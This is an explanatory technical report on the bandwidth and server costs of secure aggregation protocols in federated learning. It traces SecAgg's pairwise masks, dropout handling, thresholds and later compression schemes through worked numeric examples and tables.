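# The communication cost of secure aggregation in federated learning, and how it has been reduced

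## What secure aggregation does and how its traffic is counted

Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let a server compute the sum of many parties' private numbers without seeing any individual party's. Its best-known use is in federated learning, where many devices or institutions, called clients, train one machine-learning model together without sharing their data. Each client sends a server numerical changes to the model. These changes can still reveal private data, so secure aggregation hides them behind random numbers that are removed only from the total. Setting up those random numbers takes extra messages, and phones on slow connections have little capacity for them.

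### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the name federated learning and described a training round that later systems still use as a template. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters. Each client trains the model on its own examples and sends back an update, a vector of d numbers that records how much training changed each of the d parameters. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more examples, then uses the average to adjust the model and starts the next round.

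Nothing in this procedure requires the server to look at a single client's update. If client i holds n_i examples and computes the update x_i, the average is

$$\frac{\sum_i n_i x_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

Each client can do its own multiplication, and the server can then work from two sums.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of federated learning, cross-silo and cross-device. Cross-silo training typically joins 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, with fairly reliable computers. Cross-device training uses phones and similar hardware, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds to train a model. Phones lose power or network access, so the survey's expected failure rate is 5% or more of the clients in a round. Communication is often the main bottleneck in cross-device training, and McMahan's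 group assumed an upload speed of 1 MB per second or less.

### What one update gives away

A language model usually begins with an embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Training on a piece of text changes only the rows for the words in that text. If a client trains on "meet me tonight", the embedding part of its update has three non-zero rows, and anyone who has the update can look up which words they belong to. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) described this leak in general form. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) called it "shallow" because it reveals the words but not their order.

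Later attacks also recovered the order. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the next-word model of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, and reconstructed both the words and the sentences a user had typed. Adding noise on the phone did not prevent this. *DAGER* (2024) recovers whole batches of up to 128 texts exactly from the gradients of large language models (a gradient is the raw form of an update, before any further local training). Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, still start from the non-zero rows of the embedding table, though the signal is less clean in models that use one table for both input and output, because the output side changes every row.

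### Learning only the sum

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) proposed closing this leak by withholding individual updates from the server. They define secure aggregation as a computation in which mutually distrustful parties compute an aggregate, such as a sum, and learn nothing about each other's values except what follows from the aggregate. In the keyboard example, the server would learn that at least one client in the round typed "tonight", but not which one. The sum can still reveal something, especially when few clients contribute to it, and no secure aggregation protocol can prevent this because the server is meant to learn the sum. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) report in *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* that Google has since deployed the technique in Gboard alongside other privacy measures.

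This report compares protocols using one example round with 1,024 clients, up to half of which may collude with the server. Each client's update contains 2^20 numbers (a little over a million) at 16 bits per number. Without any protection, each client uploads 16,777,216 bits, or about 2.1 MB. Bonawitz's group used the same number of clients and the same update size for their headline measurement. The model is small by current standards and close in size to the 1.66-million-parameter image classifier that McMahan's group used to test federated learning.

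### Four tools

Most of the protocols use some combination of modular addition, pseudorandom generators, key agreement and secret sharing. All four can be illustrated with numbers below 25.

Modular addition wraps around to zero after the largest number, like a clock. Suppose three clients hold 2, 5 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 10, which keeps only the last digit. They add the random masks 7, 9 and 4, and send 9, 4 and 5. A server that sees the 9 learns nothing from it, because every digit from 0 to 9 is equally likely to have produced it. But the masks add up to 20, which is 0 modulo 10, so the three messages add up to 8 modulo 10, the true sum. Much of the traffic in secure aggregation goes into either giving the clients masks that cancel or letting the server learn the masks' total.

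A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long mask. A toy generator might start from the seed 3 and keep doubling modulo 11, which gives 6, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Two clients who share the seed can each compute the same list without sending it. The pattern in this toy is easy to spot, but nobody with realistic computing power can tell a real generator's output from random numbers without the seed. Clients can share a 256-bit seed instead of a mask of more than a million numbers.

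Diffie–Hellman key agreement gives two clients a common seed even though the server relays and reads every message between them. Suppose the base 5 and the modulus 23 are public. Alice picks the secret 7 and publishes 5^7, which is 17 modulo 23. Bob picks the secret 3 and publishes 5^3, which is 10 modulo 23. Alice raises Bob's 10 to the power 7, Bob raises Alice's 17 to the power 3, and both get 14 modulo 23. The server has seen 17 and 10, but to compute 14 it would have to recover one of the secrets or find some other shortcut. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a feasible way to do this on ordinary computers.

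Shamir secret sharing protects a secret against both loss and theft. To share the secret 5 among three clients so that any two can recover it, its owner draws a random slope, say 4, and computes 5 + 4x modulo 11 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The shares are 9, 2 and 6. Clients 1 and 2 recover the secret by computing 2·9 − 2 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Client 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because for each possible secret exactly one slope gives a share of 9 at x = 1. If recovery should require t shares, the line is replaced by a polynomial of degree t − 1. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey *Privacy-Preserving Aggregation in Federated Learning* that shares can also be added. If a second client shares the secret 3 with slope 1, its shares are 4, 5 and 6. Client 1 adds 9 and 4 to get 2 modulo 11, and client 2 adds 2 and 5 to get 7. The same formula then gives 2·2 − 7 = −3,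 or 8 modulo 11, which is the sum of the two secrets, and neither secret is exposed.

### Dropouts, thresholds and adversaries

If masks cancel only when every client takes part, the server cannot recover the sum when a client drops out, meaning that it starts a round but doesn't finish it. Zhao and Sun (2021), in *Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts*, argue that one upload per client is not enough to handle dropouts. Let x_i be client i's update, and suppose the uploads of clients 1 and 2 were enough to compute x_1 + x_2, as they would have to be in case client 3 dropped out. Then a server that received all three uploads could compute both x_1 + x_2 and x_1 + x_2 + x_3, and subtract to get x_3. So the server first announces which clients survived, and the survivors then send a second message that lets it compute the sum for that set only. A client that the server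 has counted as dropped may just be late, with its masked update still on the way, so Zhao and Sun require privacy even when the server receives the dropped clients' messages.

Two thresholds describe how many dropouts and colluding clients a protocol can tolerate. The survivor threshold U is the smallest number of clients that must finish for the server to recover the sum. The collusion threshold T is the largest number of clients that can pool what they know with the server without exposing any other client's update. Colluders can always subtract their own updates from the sum, so they learn the total of the remaining clients' updates, but the protocol hides anything more about them. U must exceed T, because otherwise the colluders could produce the unlocking messages themselves for any set of survivors and recover a client's update by comparing two sums that differ only by that client.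 In the round of 1,024 clients with T = 512, at least 513 must finish, so up to 511 can drop out.

That figure assumes honest-but-curious parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn more from the messages they receive. Malicious parties may deviate from it in any way. A malicious server can tell some clients that Alice has dropped out and others that she has not, and so collect secret shares that an honest run would never release. It can also invent clients. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, countered these attacks with registered identities and an extra exchange in which the clients sign the list of survivors. Their proof requires 2U > N + T, where N is the number of clients. With half of 1,024 clients colluding, U rises from 513 to 769, and the tolerable dropouts fall from 511 to 255. The proof covers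 only privacy, so a malicious client can still spoil the sum by submitting absurd values.

Guarantees differ, too, in what they assume about the adversary's computing power. Diffie–Hellman and pseudorandom generators give computational security, which rests on the belief that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice. Random masks and Shamir shares need no such belief. A protocol built on them alone can reach information-theoretic security, where

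$$I(\text{updates};\ \text{messages} \mid \text{sum},\ \text{colluders' data}) = 0.$$

This condition means that once the adversary knows the sum and the colluders' own data, the messages reveal nothing more about the updates, however much computing power the adversary has. Seeds can no longer replace masks, because every number in a mask must be truly random, and somebody has to deliver that randomness.

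### Counting the traffic

The most direct measure of communication cost is the number of bits each client sends and receives. Dividing this by the size of the raw update gives the expansion factor. For masked updates, the factor is above 1 even before keys are counted, because the modulus must be larger than the largest possible sum, or the total wraps around and comes out wrong. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can need 26 bits, so a client that masks each number separately uploads 26 bits per number instead of 16. For an update of about a million numbers, that is about 3.4 MB, an expansion factor of 1.625. Information theorists usually count in symbols, so a cost of "one symbol per input symbol" in their papers sounds like no overhead, although each symbol in this example would need 26 bits.

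Clients also have to exchange keys, shares and coded masks. They can do this before training ends, because none of these depend on the update. Many papers list this setup traffic separately as offline communication or leave it out, so a low upload figure may not mean a low total. In *The Capacity of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory often assumed a trusted third party who hands out the keys, and ignored the traffic needed to deliver them to clients. They separately count the amount of randomness, the traffic that distributes it and the traffic of the masked updates.

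As the number of clients grows, traffic can grow faster at the server than at any client. Phones generally cannot contact each other directly, so the server relays their messages. If each of the 1,024 clients sends one 256-bit message to every other, a client uploads about 33 kB, which is tiny compared with its update. The server receives 33.5 MB of these messages and sends out the same amount. Doubling the number of clients doubles this traffic for each client and quadruples it for the server.

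The number of message rounds within one training round also matters, because in each message round the server waits for slow clients and more clients may drop out. The 2017 protocol uses four message rounds to protect against honest-but-curious parties and five to protect against malicious ones.

A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) cut total training time by a factor of 8.5 to 12.7 compared with SecAgg, the protocol of Bonawitz's group, in realistic bandwidth settings with up to 200 clients. Its server is faster because it rebuilds only one combined mask, however many clients drop out. But the setup messages in LightSecAgg grow with the length of the update, whereas those in SecAgg consist of short keys and shares. The software also ran the setup while the clients were training, which hides the time it takes but doesn't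 reduce the data that crosses each client's connection, which a user on a metered plan still pays for.

Running time is thus a poor guide to bandwidth. Bonawitz and colleagues measured both in 2017, with 1,000 clients and updates of 100,000 numbers. The server needed 4.9 seconds of computation when no clients dropped out and 414 seconds when 30% did, because it had to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with every remaining client, but the amount of data each client transferred hardly changed.

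## 2016 to 2019: pairwise masks and a cost that grows with every client

SecAgg computes the sum of clients' updates even if some clients drop out, using one server and no other trusted party. Bonawitz and colleagues sketched it in a short paper in 2016 and published the full version, with proofs and measurements, in 2017. They wanted each phone to transfer at most twice as much data as it would by sending its update unprotected. SecAgg stays within that limit for large updates and about a thousand clients. But each client's traffic grows with the number of clients, and the server's work grows with the square of that number.

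### Masks that cancel in pairs

The 2016 paper starts from a simple protocol and fixes its flaws one at a time. In that protocol, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask. One client adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol hold the updates 2, 5 and 1, and all arithmetic is modulo 10. Alice and Bob share the mask 7, Alice and Carol share 4, and Bob and Carol share 9. The client whose name comes first in the alphabet adds the mask. Alice sends 2 + 7 + 4, which is 3 modulo 10. Bob sends 5 − 7 + 9 = 7, and Carol sends 1 − 4 − 9, which is 8 modulo 10. The three messages add up to 18, or 8 modulo 10, which is the correct sum. In general, if s_ij is the mask that clients i and j share and M is the modulus, client i sends

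$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{j>i} s_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} s_{ji} \pmod M.$$

The server receives numbers that are uniformly random except that they have the right total. This stays true for the other clients' numbers when some clients collude with the server. If Carol gives the server her two masks, the mask of 7 that Alice and Bob share still hides their individual updates.

This version requires far too much data. In the example round, each client would need 1,023 masks of 3.4 MB each, or about 3.5 GB, to protect an update of 2.1 MB. It also fails if even one client drops out.

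### Recovering from a dropout, and the hole this opens

Suppose Carol's phone loses its connection after the clients have agreed on their masks but before she uploads anything. The server adds Alice's 3 and Bob's 7 and gets 0 modulo 10, although their updates add up to 7. The masks 4 and 9, which Carol's message would have cancelled, are still in the total.

The server could ask Alice and Bob for the masks they shared with Carol. But Bob might drop out before answering, and the server would then need the masks he shared with Alice, and so on. In the worst case there would be as many recovery rounds as clients.

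To avoid this, SecAgg has each client split its masks into secret shares and give every other client one share of each mask before anyone uploads an update. Shares from any U clients are then enough to recover a missing client's masks, even if other clients also drop out. With U = 2, Alice and Bob send the server their shares of Carol's masks. The server recovers 4 and 9 and computes 0 − 4 − 9, which is 7 modulo 10.

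Suppose that Carol's phone was only slow, and her message, the number 8, arrives just after the server has recovered her masks. The server can compute 8 + 4 + 9 = 21, or 1 modulo 10, which is Carol's private update. Even a server that follows the protocol ends up with data it was not supposed to see. A dishonest server could get the same result by falsely reporting Carol as missing.

### The second mask

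To close this hole, each client adds a second mask that it shares with no partner. It splits this mask into secret shares too. Let the second masks be 6 for Alice, 3 for Bob and 5 for Carol:

| Client | Update | Pairwise masks | Second mask | Upload (modulo 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | + 7 + 4 | + 6 | 9 |
| Bob | 5 | − 7 + 9 | + 3 | 0 |
| Carol | 1 | − 4 − 9 | + 5 | 3 |

If a client's upload arrived in time, the server asks the surviving clients for shares of that client's second mask. Otherwise, it asks for shares of that client's pairwise masks. An honest client never releases both kinds of share for the same client.

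If Carol drops out, the server has 9 + 0 = 9 from Alice and Bob. It recovers their second masks, 6 and 3, and Carol's pairwise masks, 4 and 9. Subtracting all four gives −13, which is 7 modulo 10, the correct sum for Alice and Bob. If Carol's masked update, 3, then arrives late, the server can undo her pairwise masks and get 3 + 4 + 9 = 16, or 6 modulo 10. This is her update plus her second mask, 5. The server cannot recover the 5, because Alice and Bob have already released their shares for her pairwise masks and will not also release those for her second mask. Alice's update stays hidden because the server knows her second mask and the 4 she shared with Carol, but not the 7 she shares with Bob.

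Ács and Castelluccia had already used both kinds of mask in a 2011 protocol for smart electricity meters. In its recovery step, each remaining participant sent back the total of its leftover masks. Bonawitz and colleagues point out that this message is almost as long as the update, and that the protocol cannot continue if anyone drops out while sending it.

### From terabytes to kilobytes

Secret sharing makes the traffic problem much worse at first. Each client has about N masks of d numbers and must split each mask into about N shares, each as long as the mask. The traffic per client is therefore of order dN², and in the example round each client would upload about 3.6 terabytes of shares.

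Clients can avoid most of this communication by replacing the masks with 256-bit seeds and splitting only the seeds into shares. Each client then sends a 32-byte share of each of its 1,024 seeds to each of the 1,023 other clients. This totals 33.5 MB per client, still sixteen times the size of the raw update.

Diffie–Hellman key agreement removes most of the remaining communication cost. A client's single private key determines the seeds it shares with all its partners, so the client splits only two short secrets: that private key and the seed of its second mask. The shares it uploads total 65 kB.

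When the server recovers from a dropout, it learns the missing client's private key. SecAgg limits the damage in two ways. Each client uses a separate key pair to encrypt the shares that the server relays, so the recovered key doesn't let the server read them. Clients also generate fresh keys every round, so they have to repeat the setup each time.

The server could still cheat when relaying public keys by giving Alice its own key in place of Bob's. Phones generally cannot independently check each other's keys. In 2016 Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this risk in the basic protocol, arguing that the key-exchange code is short enough for outsiders to audit. The 2017 malicious-security version uses registered identities instead.

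### How many clients must finish

The 2016 paper required more than half of the clients to finish if the server was honest-but-curious. It required two thirds if the server might misreport which clients had dropped out, and four fifths if the server could also read the memory of some clients. In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues lowered these thresholds by adding a message round in which clients sign the list of survivors. With 1,024 clients, the protocol then required 513 to finish instead of 683 if the server might misreport dropouts but no clients colluded with it. If up to 341 clients might collude with the server, 683 had to finish, so 341 could drop out.

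The condition 2U > N + T behind these figures comes from counting signatures. A client releases its shares only after it has seen U signatures on the list of survivors. To collect both kinds of share for Carol, the server would need U signatures on a list that includes her and another U on a list that omits her. Each of the N − T honest clients signs only one list, while each of the T colluders can sign both, so the server can get at most N + T signatures. If 2U is larger than that, it cannot get both lists accepted. An honest-but-curious server sends everyone the same list, so U only needs to exceed T.

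### What a client transfers

If R is the number of possible values for each number in an update, the 2016 paper gives the expansion factor as

$$\frac{256(7N-4) + d\,\lceil \log_2(N(R-1)+1)\rceil + N}{d\,\lceil \log_2 R\rceil}.$$

The denominator is the size of the raw update in bits. The first term in the numerator covers keys and shares, at 256 bits each. The second is the masked update, whose numbers take more bits than those in the raw update. The last N bits are enough for a list with one bit per client showing which clients did not drop out. The 2017 formula omits these N bits.

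The 7N − 4 keys and shares include traffic in both directions. For the example round, they divide up as follows:

| Message round | Client sends | Client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing keys | 2 public keys: 64 bytes | 2(N − 1) public keys: 65 kB |
| Distributing shares | 2(N − 1) shares: 65 kB | 2(N − 1) shares: 65 kB |
| Uploading the masked update | d numbers of 26 bits: 3.4 MB | – |
| Removing the masks | N shares: 33 kB | list of survivors |

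The client uploads 98 kB of keys and shares and downloads 131 kB, for a total of 229 kB. The published expansion factor of 1.73 counts both directions, and counting only uploads would give 1.67. A later protocol therefore looks slightly better than it should when its upload-only figure is compared with SecAgg's 1.73. Neither factor includes the model download at the start of the round, which federated learning needs with or without secure aggregation.

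The next table shows the formula's results for several combinations of client count and update size, all with 16-bit inputs. Totals are multiples of the raw update's size, and the first three are published figures.

| Clients | Numbers per update | Keys and shares | Masked update | Expansion factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^20 | 0.109 | 1.625 | 1.73 |
| 16,384 | 2^24 | 0.109 | 1.875 | 1.98 |
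| 16,384 | 2^20 | 1.750 | 1.875 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 2^20 | 1.068 | 1.875 | 2.94 |
| 100,000 | 2^20 | 10.681 | 2.063 | 12.7 |
| 1,024 | 10,000 | 11.462 | 1.625 | 13.1 |

In the example round, most of the overhead comes from the wider numbers, which add 62.5% to the raw update, while keys and shares add 11%. The next row has sixteen times as many clients and updates sixteen times as long, so keys and shares still add 11%. The increase from 1.73 to 1.98 comes entirely from the four extra bits that each number needs to hold a larger sum.

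The headline figures thus come from settings that favor SecAgg. With 16-bit inputs, keys and shares add roughly 112N/d to the expansion factor, where N is the number of clients and d is the number of values in the update. If updates stay at 2^20 values, the factor reaches 2 at about 2,300 clients. At about 9,400 clients, the keys and shares take up as much data as the raw update, and at 100,000 clients they total 22 MB for a 2 MB update.

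Keys and shares also dominate the traffic when updates are small. An update of 10,000 numbers takes only 20 kB unmasked, but in a round with 1,024 clients, each client must also transfer 229 kB of keys and shares. At that round size, an update needs at least 306,000 numbers to keep total traffic within twice its unmasked size. Sending fewer bits per number reduces the total traffic but not the keys and shares, which then make up more of it.

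Key exchange between every pair of clients is also easier to avoid than the wider modulus. Any protocol that adds masked numbers one by one needs the wider modulus, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets its modulus by the same rule as the 2016 formula. But a protocol can compute a sum without having every pair of clients exchange keys, and most of the later savings in setup traffic come from removing that requirement.

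Measured traffic is higher than the formula's estimate. In a test between data centres, Bonawitz and colleagues used updates of 100,000 numbers at 62 bits each, or 0.78 MB per update. Each client transferred 0.95 MB with 500 clients in the round and 1.15 MB with 1,000. Each additional client therefore added about 400 bytes to every other client's traffic, compared with the formula's 224. Encryption overhead and message headers, which the formula leaves out, probably explain much of the gap.

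### The server's work grows faster than the traffic

The server would have to regenerate masks even with unlimited bandwidth. If D clients drop out after distributing their shares, it has to generate D(N − D) full-length pairwise masks, plus the second mask for each of the N − D survivors.

This count fits the measurements well. With 1,000 clients, the server must generate 90,900 masks if 10% drop out and 210,700 if 30% do, which is 2.3 times as many. Bonawitz and colleagues measured 181 seconds of server computation in the first case and 414 seconds in the second, also 2.3 times as much. All their simulated dropouts happened at the worst moment, after clients had sent their shares but before the server received their masked updates. Clients that drop out earlier require much less server computation, because the remaining clients can compute their masks without them.

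In the example round, if 102 of the 1,024 clients drop out, the server has to generate about 95,000 masks with more than a million numbers each.

### Google's solution in 2019: smaller groups

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google had built to train models on Android phones. It reports that several costs of SecAgg, above all the server's computation, grow with the square of the number of users, and that in practice this limited a single run of the protocol to hundreds of users.

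The system avoided the limit by dividing the clients in a round among several server processes called aggregators. Each aggregator ran SecAgg on its own group and produced an intermediate sum. A master aggregator then added the intermediate sums without cryptographic protection. Engineers could set a minimum group size for each training task.

If the server in the example round splits the 1,024 clients into four groups of 256, each client exchanges 57 kB of keys and shares instead of 229 kB. Each masked number needs 24 bits instead of 26, because it only has to hold the sum of one group. The expansion factor falls from 1.73 to 1.53. At a dropout rate of 10%, the server regenerates about a quarter as many masks.

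Splitting the clients into groups weakens their privacy, because the server learns four sums instead of one. If only one person in the round typed a particular word, the server can narrow that person down to a group of 256 clients. Each sum reveals more about its clients when the groups are smaller.

Protection against collusion also becomes weaker. With a threshold of 129 in each group, 129 colluders in one group could help the server unmask everyone else in it, while a single run over all 1,024 clients could withstand 512. Suppose half of the clients collude and the server assigns clients to groups at random. Any given group then has a 47% chance of containing enough colluders to unmask the rest. Raising the threshold to 171 reduces that chance to less than one in a million, but the group can then lose only 85 clients instead of 127. A malicious server could also ignore the random assignment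 and choose which groups its accomplices join.

These losses were tolerable for Google's workload at the time. Bonawitz and colleagues found that a few hundred updates per round were enough for most models, with diminishing returns from adding more. On average, between 6% and 10% of devices dropped out, far fewer than even the stricter threshold allows. To make up for dropouts and slow phones, the server typically invited 130% of the devices it needed. SecAgg also had the fairly modest stated purpose of protecting updates from an honest-but-curious attacker who could read an aggregator's memory.

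By 2023 Xu and colleagues were aiming for much larger rounds of 6,500 clients, partly because larger rounds gave stronger guarantees of differential privacy (a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the trained model). Their smallest language model had 2.4 million parameters. If all 6,500 clients ran the original SecAgg together, using 16-bit numbers, each would transfer 1.5 MB of keys and shares on top of its masked update. The expansion factor would be 2.1, only slightly over the 2017 budget. But with 10% dropouts, the server would have to regenerate 3.8 million masks of 2.4 million numbers each, which makes its computation a far more serious obstacle at this scale than the phones' bandwidth.

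Google later moved from the original protocol to SecAgg+, a more efficient version in which each client exchanges keys with only a few others, from *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*. According to Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, the newer version handles thousands of clients per round, and Google has used it to train Gboard language models and the models that select text on Android.

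### Where the original design is still cheap

With few clients, most of these costs hardly matter. In *SecFD-FL*, Rashid, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast demand for electric-vehicle charging, with five charging stations or five cars as the clients. Each of the ten pairs of clients exchanges 64 bytes, 640 bytes in total, only once for all 50 rounds of training. The model itself accounts for 1,830 kB of traffic in every round.

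The key exchange is so small partly because the protocol uses only the first step of SecAgg's derivation, the pairwise masks, and omits the second mask and the secret shares. No client has to reveal a key, so the same keys can last for the whole training run. But if one charging station goes offline during a round, its partners' masks don't cancel and the sum is useless. Rashid's group also draws the masks from a bell curve with a spread of 1,000 instead of using uniform numbers and a modulus. These masks hide model weights of around 0.01 very well, but not perfectly as uniform masks would.

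Leaving out dropout recovery saves very little here. By the 2016 formula, the full protocol's keys and shares would take up 992 bytes per client in each round, or about 5 kB for all five clients. That is less than 0.3% of the model traffic, and training could then continue if a station dropped out.

Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, ran the full protocol, second mask included, with 10, 40 and 70 simulated hospitals. Their model classifies recordings of brain activity and has 60,034 parameters, so an update at 32 bits per number takes up 240 kB. Averaged over 100 rounds, each client's traffic and the server's computing time per round were:

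| Clients | Traffic per client | Server computation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252 kB | 0.05 s |
| 40 | 279 kB | 1.7 s |
| 70 | 307 kB | 8.0 s |

The traffic grows linearly, by about 900 bytes for each additional client. That is four times what the formula predicts, though Rajabi and Toorani counted complete serialized messages, not just keys and shares. Even with 70 clients, the keys and shares add only 28% to the size of the update.

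The server's time grows much faster. With seven times as many clients, the server takes 150 times as long, which is more than the square of the increase in clients. A likely cause is that the server has to recover the second masks from their shares. Bonawitz and colleagues note that this step takes time proportional to the cube of the number of clients, unless the server reuses intermediate results. Dropouts cannot be the cause, because the experiment had none. Despite this growth, the server spent only 8 seconds on secure aggregation in a training round of about five minutes. The figures for 70 clients come from a single run, and all the simulations ran on one computer.

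## From 2019: sending fewer bits per update

In the example round, each client's masked update takes 3.4 MB and its keys and shares only 229 kB, so the update is the obvious part to shrink. Engineers had two well-tested ways to shrink updates sent without secure aggregation. Quantization rounds each number to one of a few levels, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers. Both need changes under secure aggregation, because the server may see only the sum of the clients' updates.

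### What masking rules out

A client has to compress its update before masking it, because compression exploits patterns and a masked update has none. For example, masking turns an update of a million numbers, 99% of them zeros, into a million uniformly random numbers.

The server then receives the sum of the compressed updates and has to decompress that. Prasad, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Reconciling Security and Communication Efficiency in Federated Learning*, give the condition that makes this possible. Decompression must be linear, so that

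$$\text{decompress}\Big(\sum_i \text{compress}(x_i)\Big) = \sum_i \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(x_i)).$$

Many common methods fail this test. Suppose Alice sends a 3 in units of 0.1 and Bob sends a 3 in units of 0.01. The server gets 6 and cannot find the true total of 0.33. All clients therefore have to use the same scale.

Clients also have to send the same positions. If Alice sends her entry at position 1 and Bob does not, the mask they share at that position stays in the sum. The server could recover the leftover masks one by one, but doing so would expose individual updates. In *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Ergün, Sami and Güler (2021) measured how often independently chosen positions overlap when 30 clients train an image classifier and each keeps a tenth of its entries. When clients picked positions at random, two clients shared about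 10% of their positions. When clients kept their largest entries, the overlap began at about 30% and fell to about 10% during training.

Summing 1,024 updates without overflow requires ten extra bits per number, however coarsely clients round. Bonawitz, Salehi and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation*, point out that a one-bit value therefore needs 11 bits, an expansion factor of 11. In the example round, going from 16 bits to one would shrink an unmasked update sixteenfold, but would shrink the masked update only from 3.4 MB to 1.44 MB.

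### Fitting the modulus to the sum

The ten extra bits cover the worst case, in which every client sends the largest possible value at the same position. Real updates rarely come close to this, so the 2019 paper saves bits by choosing a modulus that fits the sums that occur in practice.

It relies on the fact that in modular addition, individual values can overflow the range without affecting the result, as long as their sum stays within it. Suppose the server reads results modulo 10 as numbers from −5 to 4, and Alice, Bob and Carol hold 6, −5 and 1, which add up to 2. If Alice clips her 6 to 4 to fit the range, the total comes out as 0. If she lets it wrap around, the total is correct, because −5 is equivalent to 5 modulo 10, and 6 + 5 + 1 = 12, which is equivalent to 2.

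The server still needs the size of the sum in advance, but it cannot inspect individual updates to find it. Bonawitz and colleagues solve this with a random rotation. The server sends every client the same short seed, which the clients use to mix the entries of their updates in the same way. Rotation preserves a vector's length but spreads it evenly across the entries, so each entry of the rotated sum roughly follows a bell curve with variance ‖x‖²/d, where x is the summed update and d is its number of entries. The rotation also reduces rounding error, and for one-bit quantization the error bound grows with log d instead of d.

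Each training round then adjusts the next one:

1. Clients rotate their updates, round them to multiples of a shared step size and reduce them modulo k.
2. The server obtains the sum and draws up a histogram of its entries. If the range was too narrow, the tails of the bell curve have wrapped around to the other side.
3. The server fits a wrapped bell curve to the histogram, which gives the true spread of the sum.
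4. It picks a new step size so that an entry wraps with only a small chosen probability.

Clients send no extra information for this tuning. In the test, 10 of 100 simulated devices took part in each round and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs. The modulus was 2^8, so each masked number took 8 bits, whereas the standard rule would require 20 bits for 16-bit inputs from ten clients. Accuracy fell when the server made wrapping too unlikely, because the wider range meant coarser rounding.

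Rounding error grows with the number of clients, because each client adds its own. If an 8-bit range covers four standard deviations on either side of zero, the combined rounding error of ten clients is about 4% of a typical entry in the sum. For 1,024 clients with unrelated updates, it would be about 41%. Raising the modulus to 12 bits reduces the error to about 2.5%, and the masked update in the example round would then take 1.57 MB, less than half of the original 3.4 MB. Privacy is the same as in SecAgg, because the masks still cover every possible value.

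### Keeping only the largest entries

*Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Beguier, Andreux and Tramel, 2020) combined quantization and sparsification for small groups of institutions, such as hospitals. Each client keeps the 10% of entries with the largest magnitude and reduces each to its sign. It sends one scale factor for the whole update and adds what the compression left out to its next update.

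The protocol replaces pairwise masks with additive secret sharing among two or more servers. For example, a client working modulo 10 could split a 5 into a random 8 for one server and a 7 for the other. Each server adds up its shares from all clients, and the clients combine the servers' totals. The updates stay private unless all the servers collude. It has no recovery step for dropouts because it was designed on the assumption that institutions stay connected.

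Clients chose different positions, so they first have to find every position that at least one of them selected. They then add their signs at those positions only. Beguier and colleagues tested several ways to do this with five clients, two servers and a 1.76-million-parameter network. The table gives the total traffic needed to reach 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Handling of positions | Total traffic | What it reveals about positions |
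|---|---|---|
| Send a value for every position | 1.80 GB | Nothing beyond the final result |
| Add up the clients' choices securely | 2.03 GB | Clients learn how many chose each position |
| Add up the choices modulo 2 | 1.08 GB | Clients learn whether that number is odd or even |
| Let one server merge the lists | 0.90 GB | That server learns each client's positions |

Both SecAgg and uncompressed training without secure aggregation needed 6.61 GB, so compression reduced communication by a factor of up to 7.3. Uncompressed training reached 80% accuracy in 101 rounds and ended at 81.3%, while the compressed runs needed 110 to 114 rounds to reach 80%. The modulo-2 version needed the most rounds because a position chosen by two or four clients adds up to zero and disappears.

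The option that sends the fewest bits seriously weakens privacy for language models, because the positions of the non-zero embedding rows reveal a client's words. Beguier and colleagues advise against using it for text and recommender systems.

None of the options scales well to large numbers of phones. With five clients, the selected positions together covered 38% of the model. If 1,024 clients each picked 10% of positions independently, practically every position would be selected, and even at 1% each, the selections would together cover more than 99.99% of the model. The sum of 1,024 signs also needs 12 bits, compared with 4 for the sum of five.

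### Random positions: agreed in pairs or by everyone

Ergün and colleagues kept the pairwise masks and changed how clients choose which positions to send. In their protocol, SparseSecAgg, each pair of clients shares two seeds. One generates the usual mask, and the other selects a few random positions, each with probability α/(N − 1). A client sends its entry at a position if any of its pairs selected that position, and applies only those pairs' masks. The other client in each of those pairs sends its entry at the same position with the opposite mask, so the two masks cancel.

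With α = 0.1, a client sends about 9.5% of its entries, plus one bit per position to show which ones. These positions are random, so they reveal nothing about the client's data. In a test with 100 clients and 30% dropouts, each client sent 0.083 MB per round, a quarter of it for the list of positions, compared with 0.66 MB under SecAgg. The SecAgg figure was the same for 25 and 100 clients, so it apparently leaves out keys and shares.

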